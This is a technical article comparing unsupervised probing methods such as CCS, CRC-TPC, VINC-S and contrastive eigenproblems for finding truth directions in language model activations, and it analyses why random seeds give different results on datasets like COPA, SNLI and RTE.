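This is a weighted average of the eigenvalues. If λ₁ is larger than all the others, the average is highest only when all the weight is on v₁, so the best direction is v₁ or −v₁. There are no other local maxima, because shifting weight towards v₁ improves any other direction. If λ₁ and λ₂ are equal, every direction in the plane of v₁ and v₂ is equally good.

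Software for these methods may still use a random vector internally. For a related method, EleutherAI suggests Lanczos iteration, which computes the top eigenvector from a starting vector. When the top eigenvalue is distinct, almost any starting vector leads to the same eigenvector, except that its sign is arbitrary, as in CCS.

### Bimodal salience search

The other variant of contrastive representation clustering looks for a direction along which the differences form two tight groups. Its loss is

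(variance of the scores below 0 + variance of the scores above 0) / variance of all the scores

The loss is 0 if the scores take just two values, one on each side of zero. It is 0.5 if they are spread evenly over an interval centred on zero, and about 0.73 if they follow a bell curve.

This method belongs to the same family as CRC-TPC but has a random start. Burns and colleagues draw a random unit vector, adjust it by gradient descent for 20 epochs, and rescale it to length 1 after each step. They do this 20 times and keep the direction with the lowest loss. The method's published accuracy, like that of CCS, can hide disagreement between runs.

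In the earlier example with one sentiment axis and one truth axis, bimodal salience search has the same basins as CCS. If sentiment varies twice as strongly as truth and the steps are small, about 70% of starts lead to sentiment. Both axes have a loss of exactly zero, so keeping the run with the lowest loss out of 20 does not favour either. CRC-TPC would return the sentiment axis every time.

Like CCS, bimodal salience search can memorize, because with 600 pairs in 4,096 dimensions there is generally a direction with zero loss for almost any labelling of the training questions. CRC-TPC cannot memorize in this way, because the data determine a single line.

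### Accuracy in the original comparison

Burns and colleagues compared the methods on the same ten datasets. The table gives accuracies in percent. The mean excludes T0, which was trained on most of the datasets.

| Method | RoBERTa | DeBERTa | GPT-J | T5 | UnifiedQA | T0 | Mean without T0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCS | 62.1 | 78.5 | 61.7 | 71.5 | 82.1 | 77.6 | 71.2 |
| CRC-TPC | 65.7 | 77.0 | 60.8 | 68.3 | 78.8 | 65.3 | 70.1 |
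| Bimodal salience search | 63.6 | 77.9 | 61.9 | 67.4 | 80.0 | 79.0 | 70.2 |

(Averages of 69.2% for CRC-TPC and 69.8% for bimodal salience search also circulate, probably from an earlier version of the paper.)

CRC-TPC achieves 98% of CCS's accuracy, or 95% of its advantage over guessing. Most of the performance therefore comes from the contrast pairs and their normalization, and the CCS loss adds about one percentage point. The bias term in CCS cancels out of the predictions, so it can't explain this gap directly, but it could influence which direction training finds.

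CRC-TPC is better than CCS on RoBERTa but 12 points worse on T0, which the averages exclude. Including T0 would widen the average gap from 1.1 points to 2.9. The CCS figures come from the lowest-loss run out of ten, while CRC-TPC needs only one calculation.

Mallen and colleagues compared CCS and CRC-TPC on models that answer correctly for "Alice" and make systematic errors for "Bob". They took the gap in AUROC between a probe trained on Bob's answers and one trained on the correct answers, and measured how much of it each method recovered. When they trained on Alice's easy questions and tested on Bob's hard ones, both methods recovered 54%. When they trained on all the questions, CRC-TPC recovered 36% and CCS 15%. CRC-TPC did better on nine of the eleven datasets in that setting, so its advantage does not come from one unusual dataset. They used labels to choose the sign for both methods.

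### Why the two methods often agree

CRC-TPC seems to have nothing to do with logical consistency, but EleutherAI shows that its objective contains a form of it. Let A be the score of the "Yes" text along some direction and B the score of the "No" text. Then

Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2Cov(A, B)

The first two terms are large when the scores spread far from zero, which is roughly what the confidence term in CCS encourages. The last term is large when the two halves tend to have opposite scores, which is close to what the consistency term encourages. CRC-TPC gives all three terms a fixed weight, so it can select a direction with enough variance even if the two halves don't have opposite scores.

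### Two contrastive eigenproblems

To measure consistency relative to variance, Schouten and Bloem set up two eigenproblems, which need no random start.

Let X⁺ be the matrix whose rows are the centred "Yes" activations, and X⁻ the matching matrix for "No". Define

S = X⁺ᵀX⁺ + X⁻ᵀX⁻ and K = X⁺ᵀX⁻ + X⁻ᵀX⁺

S holds the variance within each half, and K holds the cross-covariance between the halves (both multiplied by the number of pairs). If C is the matrix of sums, X⁺ + X⁻, and D is the matrix of differences, multiplying out gives

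CᵀC = S + K and DᵀD = S − K

C retains what the two halves have in common, and D retains what differs between them. A good direction should therefore have little variance in C and a lot in D, compared with the activations themselves.

The difference form subtracts S from each matrix:

(CᵀC − S)n = Kn = λn and (DᵀD − S)t = −Kt = μt

The difference form cancels all the variance within the halves and maximizes only wᵀ(−K)w, whereas CRC-TPC maximizes wᵀ(S − K)w. The best direction for the difference form is therefore the eigenvector of K with the most negative eigenvalue, along which the product of a pair's two scores is, on average, as negative as possible. High variance in each half helps only if the halves also move in opposite ways.

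The ratio form divides by the variance instead:

CᵀCn = λSn, so λ = nᵀCᵀCn / nᵀSn = 1 + nᵀKn / nᵀSn

This ratio is 0 when the halves are exact opposites, 1 when they are uncorrelated and 2 when they are identical. Using D in place of C gives 2 − λ, so the directions are the same but in reverse order. To solve the problem, Schouten and Bloem set n = S^(−1/2)n′, which rescales the activations to have equal variance in every direction and leaves an ordinary eigenproblem for S^(−1/2)KS^(−1/2).

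A small example shows how the three methods can disagree. Suppose the activations vary along three directions at right angles, with no correlation between different directions:

| Direction | Variance in each half | Correlation between halves | CRC-TPC | Difference form | Ratio form (using D) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 0.5 | **40** | −40 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 10 | −0.5 | 30 | **10** | 1.5 |
| 3 | 4 | −1 | 16 | 8 | **2** |

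Each method selects a different direction. CRC-TPC selects the first direction, even though the two halves of a pair tend to have the same sign along it. The difference form avoids this mistake but still ranks a strong, imperfect contrast above a weak, perfect one. Only the ratio form is unaffected by the size of the activations.

Because the ratio ignores size, it can fail to single out one direction when data are scarce. With 600 pairs in 4,096 dimensions, at least 599 independent directions have zero consistency loss, and all of them also have a ratio of exactly 0. A solver could return any mixture of them, so the researcher would need more pairs, fewer dimensions or some regularization.

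The difference form also turns out to match a geometric idea from the CCS variant that looks for a plane in which the halves are mirror images. If r is a unit vector at right angles to the plane, the squared distance between x⁺ and the reflection of x⁻ is

‖x⁺ − x⁻‖² + 4(r·x⁺)(r·x⁻)

The first term does not depend on r, so the best mirror minimizes the sum of the products, rᵀKr/2. The published variant uses ordinary distances rather than squared ones, so its solution can differ.

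Schouten and Bloem also hoped to find two directions, one for classifying statements and another for changing how the model treats them. Sums and differences give the same eigenvectors in both forms, so neither form can separate the two directions.

### How their accuracy compares with 30 CCS seeds

The table compares these methods with the range across the 30 CCS runs on Llama-2-7b. Accuracies are in percent.

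| Dataset and token | CCS range | CRC-TPC | Difference form | Ratio form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons, answer | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Translations, answer | 99 | 98 | 98 | 98 |
| Cities, answer | 99 | 99 | 99 | 99 |
| Amazon, answer | 94 | 94 | 94 | 94 |
| IMDb, answer | 86–88 | 87 | 87 | 87 |
| EntailmentBank, answer | 84–87 | 82 | 84 | 86 |
| SNLI, answer | 49–90 | 77 | 82 | 73 |
| COPA, answer | 51–68 | 54 | 53 | 52 |
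| RTE, answer | 46–61 | 49 | 50 | 50 |
| Comparisons, full stop | 92 | 56 | 93 | 94 |
| Translations, full stop | 99 | 99 | 99 | 99 |
| Cities, full stop | 98–99 | 51 | 99 | 99 |
| Amazon, full stop | 92–93 | 53 | 93 | 93 |
| IMDb, full stop | 87–89 | 87 | 89 | 88 |
| EntailmentBank, full stop | 48–94 | 86 | 89 | 90 |
| SNLI, full stop | 81–93 | 81 | 87 | 87 |
| COPA, full stop | 47–52 | 49 | 48 | 47 |
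| RTE, full stop | 45–68 | 58 | 58 | 56 |

On datasets where all the CCS runs score about the same, the solutions to both eigenproblems score within about two points of them. When the runs vary, the solutions score between the worst and best runs. The ratio form's high scores on the easy datasets suggest that the tie between hundreds of directions did not occur there, since probes trained only for consistency did much worse.

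On SNLI at the answer token, the difference form scores 11 points above the CCS mean but 4 points below the median run. It is therefore clearly better, on average, than training CCS once with a random seed. On EntailmentBank at the full stop, both eigenproblems also score between the CCS mean and median, so they avoid the worst failures but do not recover the best probes.

At the answer token, CRC-TPC does almost as well as the difference form, averaging 82% over the nine datasets compared with 83%. At the full stop, CRC-TPC averages 69% and the difference form 84%. Nearly all of this gap comes from the comparisons, cities and Amazon datasets.

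On those three datasets, the answer is present in the differences but not in their top principal component:

| Dataset, full stop | First component | Best of the first five |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 56% | 94% (fourth) |
| Cities | 51% | 97% (second) |
| Amazon | 53% | 92% (second) |

Schouten and Bloem think the first component there is probably a direction with high overall variance. This fits the algebra, because CRC-TPC and the difference form differ only in the removal of S from the objective. Someone without labels could not use accuracy to find out that the second or fourth component was the one to use, and CRC-TPC would return the same useless direction on every run.

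### VINC-S

EleutherAI developed another relative of CRC-TPC in 2023, called VINC-S, for variance, invariance, negative covariance and supervision. It finds the unit vector w that maximizes

wᵀ(αA_variance + βA_invariance + γA_consistency + σA_supervision)w

Each A is a matrix computed from the activations, and the researcher chooses the four weights:

- The variance term is the variance within the "Yes" and "No" texts.
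- The invariance term penalizes different scores for paraphrases of the same statement.
- The consistency term is the negative cross-covariance between the two halves.
- The supervision term uses labels, where available, to favour the direction between the average true and the average false activation.

When a statement has several paraphrases, the method averages their activations before computing the variance and consistency terms. The solution is the eigenvector with the most positive eigenvalue. Setting α = γ and the other weights to zero gives CRC-TPC, and keeping only γ gives the difference form of Schouten and Bloem.

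The experiments with VINC-S gave a different result from those on Llama-2-7b. EleutherAI trained probes on Alice's easy questions and tested them on Bob's hard ones. On average across all layers, the consistency term hurt performance and the variance term helped. The best settings used variance without consistency and had an AUROC of 0.648, compared with 0.611 for CRC-TPC and 0.630 for the difference between the class means.

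These effects are small, and the setting is different. The probes read the answer token, where CRC-TPC and the difference form also score about the same on Llama-2-7b. The models' fine-tuning had not covered that position, so the activations there may be unusual. The results are weak evidence against removing the variance term in general, but they show that its usefulness depends on the task. EleutherAI considers the empirical side of the project largely unsuccessful because no method generalized predictably better than the others.

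Laurito, Belrose and colleagues (2025) make VINC, the unsupervised version, the default in *CCS-Lib*, a software package for such probes, and recommend it as a faster alternative to CCS. The package also includes a version of CCS that trains faster by using a different optimizer, L-BFGS. That version still searches downhill from a starting point, so the faster optimizer does not by itself remove the dependence on the seed.

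### The same answer every time can still be wrong

A closed-form method always gives the same direction for the same data, but that direction may not represent truth. CRC-TPC was hardly better than guessing on the random-word prompts for Mistral-7B and on the cities dataset at the full stop. Repeating the calculation would not reveal either failure, whereas with CCS a researcher can at least see from disagreement between seeds that something is wrong.

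The data sample can also take over the role of the seed. In the sentiment and truth example, suppose sentiment varies a times as strongly as truth and the two have a small accidental correlation r in the sample. The top principal component then lies at an angle φ to the sentiment axis, where

tan 2φ = 2ar / (a² − 1)

With 600 pairs of independent features, r is typically about 0.04 in size and equally likely to be positive or negative. Take one sample with r = 0.04 and another with r = −0.04:

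| Strength of sentiment relative to truth (a) | Ratio of the top two eigenvalues, without the correlation | Angle between the two samples' directions |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 3° |
| 1.1 | 1.21 | 23° |
| 1.01 | 1.02 | 76° |

When one feature clearly dominates, the top component hardly depends on the sample. If two features are almost equally strong, the component is a mixture of both, and a new sample can rotate it by most of a right angle. The two features then nearly cancel in the score for half of the questions, so other small differences between the texts can decide the answer. Recomputing the direction on random subsets of the pairs would reveal this instability without labels.

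*Ground-Truth Label Imbalance Impairs the Performance of Contrast-Consistent Search* reports that unbalanced training data harm both CCS and other unsupervised methods that use contrast pairs. If a share q of the correct answers is "Yes", centring reduces the variance of the truth feature to 4q(1 − q) times its value in balanced data. If sentiment is 0.8 times as strong as truth, for example, CRC-TPC finds truth in a balanced sample but finds sentiment once more than 80% of the correct answers are "Yes", because sentiment then has the larger variance.

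More recent methods have not solved the wider problem. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested existing and new techniques on datasets designed around three realistic difficulties, and no technique performed reliably well on all three.

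## Several distinct solutions or optimization noise

Two CCS runs can disagree because they reached separate minima, stopped at different points in a flat region of the loss, had not finished training, or memorized different answers to the training questions. The right response depends on the cause, since longer training would help unfinished runs but not runs that found different features.

### Tests that separate the explanations

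The table shows what each explanation predicts after correcting for sign flips. "Deviant" runs are those whose answers differ from those of most other runs. None of these tests requires labels.

| Test | Separate minima | Flat valley | Unfinished training | Overfitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training loss of deviant runs | Low | Low | High | Low |
| Their loss on new pairs | Low | Low | High | High |
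| Longer training | Groups stay apart | Answers barely change | Runs converge | Runs stay apart |
| Agreement on new questions | High within groups, low between them | High for nearly all runs | Low for unfinished runs, even with each other | Low for most runs |
| Loss on the path between two runs | Rises, then falls | Stays low | Falls towards the better run | Rises, then falls |
| Training on a new sample | The same groups return | Answers barely change | Some runs fail again | Runs give new answers |

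The easiest test is to compare losses, which training already computes. But a higher loss doesn't prove that a run hasn't converged. In the earlier example where sentiment varies twice as much as truth, the loss at the truth minimum is more than 300 times the loss at the sentiment minimum, even though both are minima. Rescaling the probes so that their scores have the same standard deviation would make the comparison fairer.

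Even with longer training, a run that is merely stuck can look like a separate minimum. A pair with both probabilities close to 1 is as inconsistent as possible, yet it hardly affects the gradient, because the sigmoid is almost flat there. A run with many such pairs may barely change for thousands of steps. Dividing all the probe's weights by ten before continuing would make the gradient useful again and leave the probe's answers unchanged, apart from any effect of the bias on the probabilities.

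The agreement test compares every pair of runs on questions that none of them trained on, so thirty runs give 435 comparisons. If half the runs learned truth and half learned an unrelated feature, 210 of the comparisons would show high agreement and 225 would show agreement close to chance. If the second half had instead learned nothing, their agreement with each other would also be close to chance. Accuracy can't distinguish these cases, because a probe that has learned an irrelevant feature and one that has learned nothing both score about 50%.

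The path test measures the loss of the mixed probe

θ(α) = (1 − α)θ₁ + αθ₂

as α goes from 0 to 1. Mixing two vectors at an angle gives a shorter one, which raises the loss even in a flat valley, so the researcher should adjust the length at each point. This doesn't remove a real ridge. Halfway between the sentiment and truth probes in the example where both features are equally strong, half of the pairs have a score of exactly zero, whatever the length of the weights. A ridge on the straight line still leaves open the possibility of a curved path around it, and two probes that memorized different answers would have a ridge between them too.

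Resampling the data helps with that last problem. A bootstrap sample is drawn with replacement and has as many pairs as the original set, so it includes about 63% of the original pairs. Probes that memorize would learn different arbitrary answers from each sample. If probes trained on different samples still give the same groups of answers on a common set of test questions, those groups probably reflect features that the model represents.

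### Icasso, a precedent from signal processing

The results of independent component analysis (ICA) can also depend on the random start. ICA is used to separate sources that are mixed together in recordings, such as heartbeats and eye movements in a recording of brain activity. FastICA, a common ICA algorithm, starts from a random guess and may return different components each time it is run.

In *ICASSO* (2003), Himberg and Hyvärinen presented software for judging which components from independent component analysis (ICA) to trust. They distinguish algorithmic reliability, which is how little the results depend on the starting point, from statistical reliability, which is how little they depend on the particular finite sample. An algorithm may get stuck in a poor local minimum, but there may also be several equally good minima, because real data never fit the ICA model exactly.

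The software, called Icasso, works as follows:

1. Run FastICA many times with new starting points, bootstrap samples or both.
2. Compute the absolute correlation between every two estimated components, which ignores their signs.
3. Group the estimates by average-linkage clustering, which repeatedly merges the two groups with the highest average similarity.
4. Give each group a quality index, equal to the average similarity within the group minus the average similarity to estimates outside it.
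5. Plot the groups so that the user can decide how many there are and which to keep.

Himberg and Hyvärinen tried it on a two-minute magnetic recording of brain activity from 122 sensors, reduced to 20 dimensions. Fifteen runs with 20 components each gave 300 estimates. The tightest groups included signals from eye movements, the heartbeat, biting muscles and a digital watch, all of which earlier studies had identified. The fourth-ranked group was also very stable, even when the researchers repeated the experiment or changed the settings, but they had no physiological explanation for it. They could therefore tell from stability across runs that a component was reproducible, but not what it represented.

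They also point out that choosing the best run by an overall score would not show how reliable its individual components are. Keeping only the lowest-loss CCS run has the same limitation, because it discards the information needed to see whether the runs form groups.

Icasso users have to choose the number of groups and the number of runs. Three measures of the best number of groups in the brain data gave 9, 12 and 21. Aalto University's *Icasso documentation* says that more runs are generally better, and suggests that 50 might be suitable when each run extracts 15 components. The Python version described in stabilized-ica's *Icasso algorithm* keeps the absolute correlation and average-linkage clustering.

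Applying this to CCS would be simpler, because each run produces only one direction. A suitable similarity between runs i and j is the absolute correlation of their scores:

|θᵢᵀMθⱼ| / √(θᵢᵀMθᵢ · θⱼᵀMθⱼ)

where M is the covariance matrix of the differences between the two activations of each pair. Unlike the cosine, this measure ignores directions along which the data do not vary.

Suppose 20 of 30 runs correlate at 0.95 with each other and at 0.1 with the other ten. The group of 20 has a quality index of 0.85. If the other ten share a second feature and also correlate at 0.95 with each other, their index is 0.86, but if they correlate at only 0.1 with each other, it is 0.09. Group size also affects the index, because each estimate has a similarity of 1 with itself. A single failed run in a group of its own would therefore have an index of 0.9.

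### What researchers have tested in CCS

Farquhar and colleagues, Schouten and Bloem, *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, and Roger's *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find* all trained CCS from many seeds. None of the four studies reports whether the outlying runs had a higher loss, whether longer training made runs converge, or how often two seeds gave the same answers. They also don't report how the loss changed between two seeds or whether groups returned on resampled data.

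Some results come close to these tests. The planted-feature experiments compare each run's answers with two known sets of labels, which can reveal groups of runs if the runs follow either set. Roger compared the directions of different seeds and measured the loss on new data, but didn't report whether the runs with unusual directions also had a high loss.

Farquhar and colleagues measured agreement between CCS and a method based on principal components, averaged over ten CCS seeds. They compared it with what they would expect from two methods with accuracies a and b that made independent mistakes:

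ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)

The two methods agreed more than this in every case. The same calculation for pairs of CCS runs would show whether the poor runs on a dataset have anything in common, but it can't be done from the published averages, which combine all ten seeds.

### Planted features

The best evidence for distinct solutions comes from experiments in which researchers added a second feature to the prompts. Farquhar and colleagues did this with film reviews, yes-or-no questions about a passage (the BoolQ dataset) and topic questions from DBpedia. They tested Chinchilla-70B, T5-11B and T5-FLAN-XXL, using 50 CCS seeds in each setting.

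In the random-word experiment on Chinchilla, many seeds sorted the film reviews perfectly by whether the prompt ended in "Banana" or "Shed", which failed training wouldn't produce. But sentiment accuracy was around 50%, so most of the remaining seeds had not found sentiment. The seeds therefore include one clear group and some runs that nobody has explained.

The topic questions give a cleaner result because the two groups of Chinchilla seeds followed two known features, the correct topic and the added word. Principal component analysis and k-means clustering, which don't use CCS's loss, did well on the correct topic. The first principal component separated the correct answers, and the second separated the words. This fits the earlier two-feature example, in which a large share of random starts can still converge on the weaker feature.

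When the paper came out, a reader objected online that a probe for "Banana" should have a high CCS loss, because both halves of each contrast pair end in the same word.

One of the researchers replied that the probe detects the combination of the added word and the answer before it. Like the combined animal feature in the earlier example, this combination differs between the two halves, and normalization does not remove it. For instance, the probe might give a high probability to "positive" with "Banana" and to "negative" with "Shed", so its prediction for each question would depend only on the added word.

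The reader accepted the algebra but was surprised that a model would give the combination its own direction. The researcher said that unpublished plots supported the idea, although he couldn't remember whether they came from the random-word experiment. He thought such combinations might be especially useful in text where a yes or no follows a statement, but called this speculation. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* gives the same explanation in more detail and cites a 2024 post by Sam Marks as evidence that models represent such combinations.

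The reply answers the objection, but the paper doesn't report the loss of individual runs, so we can't check that the runs that followed the word had a low loss.

A third solution is also algebraically possible. Let g be the sentiment of the review, w the added word and e the answer at the end, each equal to 1 or −1. The products e·g, e·w and e·g·w all change sign between the two halves of a pair, so a probe could learn the sentiment, the word, or whether g and w are equal. A probe that learned the last of these would score 50% on both sentiment and the word, which might account for some of the unexplained runs. Scoring the existing probes against g·w would test this.

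### When a character states an opinion

When the prompt instead stated Alice's opinion of the review, most Chinchilla seeds produced probes that tracked her opinion, and the seeds no longer fell into two groups. Apparently, training can converge on a planted feature from nearly all starting vectors if the feature is strong enough.

Farquhar and colleagues also varied how many times the prompt repeated Alice's opinion, from zero to seven. One mention was enough for Chinchilla and T5-11B. T5-FLAN-XXL needed more, and with five mentions its seeds were still more divided than Chinchilla's. This is evidence that the strength of the feature causes the change, because the reviews and the training procedure stayed the same.

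It is less clear what the probes learned about Alice. The researchers say their results would look the same if a probe only checked whether the word "positive" or "negative" at the end matched the one in her opinion. Such a match would be a distinct feature, but finding it wouldn't show that the model represents her beliefs.

The Chinchilla seeds also split in the version where Alice misidentifies companies. Half the test questions were about companies, so a probe that follows Alice and one that follows the truth would agree on 50% of the questions, as would two unrelated features.

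With T5-11B, CCS scored about 60% on the other topics and much higher on companies, even with the normal prompt, in which Alice answers correctly. The researchers think the probe had mostly learned to recognize companies, a feature nobody had deliberately added to the data. A probe that detected only this feature would get every company question right. It would also be right on other questions when "company" was the wrong option, and at chance on the rest. Since the wrong option was drawn at random from 13 topics, its accuracy on non-company questions would be about 54%, which is close enough to the reported 60% to make the explanation plausible.

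The evidence from other models is mixed. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* reports that when random words were added, all the Mistral-7B probes followed the added word and scored at chance on sentiment, so the seeds did not split into groups. Alice's opinion often distracted probes on the other models, but most Mistral-7B probes found neither her opinion nor the true sentiment. Some may have learned whether Alice was right, the third solution from the algebra, but the chart for this experiment scores them only on sentiment and on her opinion.

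These experiments show that different starting vectors can lead CCS to different features on the same data. They don't measure how often this happens on ordinary datasets, where no one has added a clean and perfectly balanced distraction.

### The case of COPA

COPA is the best-documented ordinary dataset on which a second feature may explain the disagreement between seeds. Each prompt gives an event and asks which of two choices is its more likely cause or effect. One prompt in a contrast pair ends in "choice 1" and the other in "choice 2".

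Schouten and Bloem applied the difference form of their eigenproblem to the answer token and found two eigenvalues that stood out from the rest. They think the top direction tracks how pleasant an answer is, based on reading the questions with the most extreme scores.

The appendix lists ten such questions. In one, a host serves dinner to his guests. The text with the answer "His guests went hungry" scores 3.23, and the text with "His guests were gracious" scores −2.25. In another, a scientist conducts an experiment, and "She fabricated her data" scores 3.91 while "She validated her theory" scores −2.94. The less pleasant choice scores higher in all ten questions, but by common sense it is correct in only three.

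The appendix also lists six questions with scores close to zero. In one, someone pushes the gas pedal and either the car accelerates or its door opens, so neither choice is clearly more pleasant. This supports the interpretation, but the researchers identified the theme after seeing the examples. A stronger test would have people mark the more pleasant choice in every question without seeing the scores, then measure how well the direction predicts their marks.

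The top direction answers 53% of the COPA questions correctly, and the second answers 70%. The second principal component of the pair differences answers 71%. So the model represents the correct answer to some extent, but the strongest contrast in the data is something else.

The best of the 30 CCS runs scored 68%. The earlier two-group calculation puts about 31% of the runs at that accuracy and the rest at 55%. The lower figure equals the published median, as expected if most starts led the probe to something other than truth. But a smooth spread of accuracies could produce the same summary figures, and the mean and median may come from different batches of runs.

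No one has shown that a particular poor run learned sentiment. An easy check would be to correlate each run's scores with those of the top two directions. If the poor runs correlated strongly with the sentiment direction and the best ones with the second direction, COPA would be a real case of two solutions. Without that check, separate features are the most likely explanation for COPA at the answer token, though the evidence is indirect. At the full stop, every run scored between 47% and 52%, so there is no successful group to explain.

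### Flat eigenvalue spectra

Schouten and Bloem extend the argument from COPA to the other datasets. If a dataset isolates one feature, the top eigenvalue should be much larger than the others. Their chart of the ten largest eigenvalues shows this for Amazon, while COPA has a flatter spectrum and SNLI an even more diffuse one. They report that spectra are consistently more diffuse where CCS is less reliable, and conclude that datasets that fail to isolate a single feature can explain the large variation in accuracy.

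The pattern is unlikely to be pure coincidence. If four of the nine datasets are unstable and exactly those four have flat spectra, the chance of a random match is 1 in 126. However, the comparison is visual, without a measure of flatness or a correlation, and knowing which datasets are unstable may influence how someone sees their spectra. It also covers only one layer of one model, and the chart uses only the answer token. EntailmentBank is hard to classify there because its published figures conflict.

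A larger problem is that a flat spectrum can have more than one cause. Two strong features would make the top two eigenvalues similar. But if the model represents truth only weakly, the top eigenvalue may also be barely larger than those that arise by chance from a limited sample. CCS would then be unreliable because the signal is weak, and the other directions might not represent anything meaningful.

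A researcher could estimate the chance level by repeatedly matching each "Yes" text with the "No" text of a different question and recomputing the eigenvalues. If several eigenvalues from the original pairs exceeded that level, this would support the claim that there are several contrastive features. The published spectra suggest that CCS may be unstable, but they are weaker evidence of why.

### Datasets on which every run succeeds

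On datasets such as cities and Amazon, all the runs were accurate, so they must agree on most questions. A flat valley in the loss is therefore the best explanation for any remaining difference in direction. Roger's ten runs on other models also had cosines well below 1 on datasets where CCS was accurate, as expected with a flat valley.

A footnote in *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find* is the closest thing to a path test. Roger trained a series of accurate probes at right angles to each other. He says that combining two of them gives another probe with low loss and high accuracy, if its length and bias are adjusted. That would be very surprising if the probes used unrelated features, because their scores would cancel on about half of the questions. He ran these experiments with an older version of the code and did not publish them, and the probes came from a constrained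 search instead of independent seeds. Still, the result is consistent with a broad valley of low-loss probes that all separate roughly the same true and false statements.

Roger instead argued that finding the direction that holds the model's beliefs would take at least 20 bits of information, because combinations of good probes are often good too. This matters more for someone who wants to remove or change the model's representation of truth than for someone who only wants answers.

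Overfitting may explain why the test loss sometimes exceeded that of a constant guess, but on these datasets it mainly affects confidence. If the runs had memorized unrelated answers, their accuracy on new questions would have fallen towards 50%.

More varied training data should reduce disagreement between seeds that comes from overfitting. Farquhar and colleagues compared one prompt template with several and found no major effect overall. For film reviews on Chinchilla, the single template gave slightly higher accuracy and less variation between seeds. This is evidence against memorization as the main cause there, but it is weak because several wordings of the same reviews add less information than new reviews would.

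### SNLI, EntailmentBank and RTE

On SNLI and EntailmentBank, some runs do very well and others do little better than chance. This split could come from separate minima or from some runs that stopped before converging. We can't determine from the published accuracies whether the poor runs make similar predictions.

Schouten and Bloem report accuracies of 77%, 59%, 77%, 60% and 56% for the first five principal components of SNLI at the answer token. Truth is therefore spread over at least two directions, and a run that combines them might score higher than either direction alone, which could explain how the best run reached 90%. A run that found the top component would score 77%, well above the 59% estimated earlier for the poor group. Some poor runs may have found one of the components that score between 56% and 60%, but many other directions weakly related to truth would give similar accuracies.

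A stronger rival feature is a less convincing explanation for the results on EntailmentBank at the full stop, because the top principal component already scores 86% there. Yet about a third of the runs seem to have failed. Unfinished training is a serious possibility, and the first things to check are the loss of the failed runs and whether they improve with more steps. The cause is still unknown for both datasets.

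RTE is different because most runs are close to chance. At the answer token, the median is 50% and the best run scores 61%. Truth may be too weak for CCS to find reliably, which would explain this without a second feature. In a more extreme case, Farquhar and colleagues found that all the unsupervised methods were around chance on T5-11B with topic questions and random words, although logistic regression could solve the task.

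But the RTE runs probably aren't all guessing. Guessing would produce their standard deviation of 6 points only if the test set had about 70 questions, and a larger test set would make the standard deviation smaller. The second principal component also scores 68% at the answer token and 66% at the full stop, while the first scores 49% and 58%. Even with only 100 test questions, 68% would be 3.6 standard deviations above chance. Most likely, different runs pick up a weak truth direction to different degrees, along with much that has nothing to do with truth. The resampling test can check whether those other parts form a stable rival feature or change with every sample.
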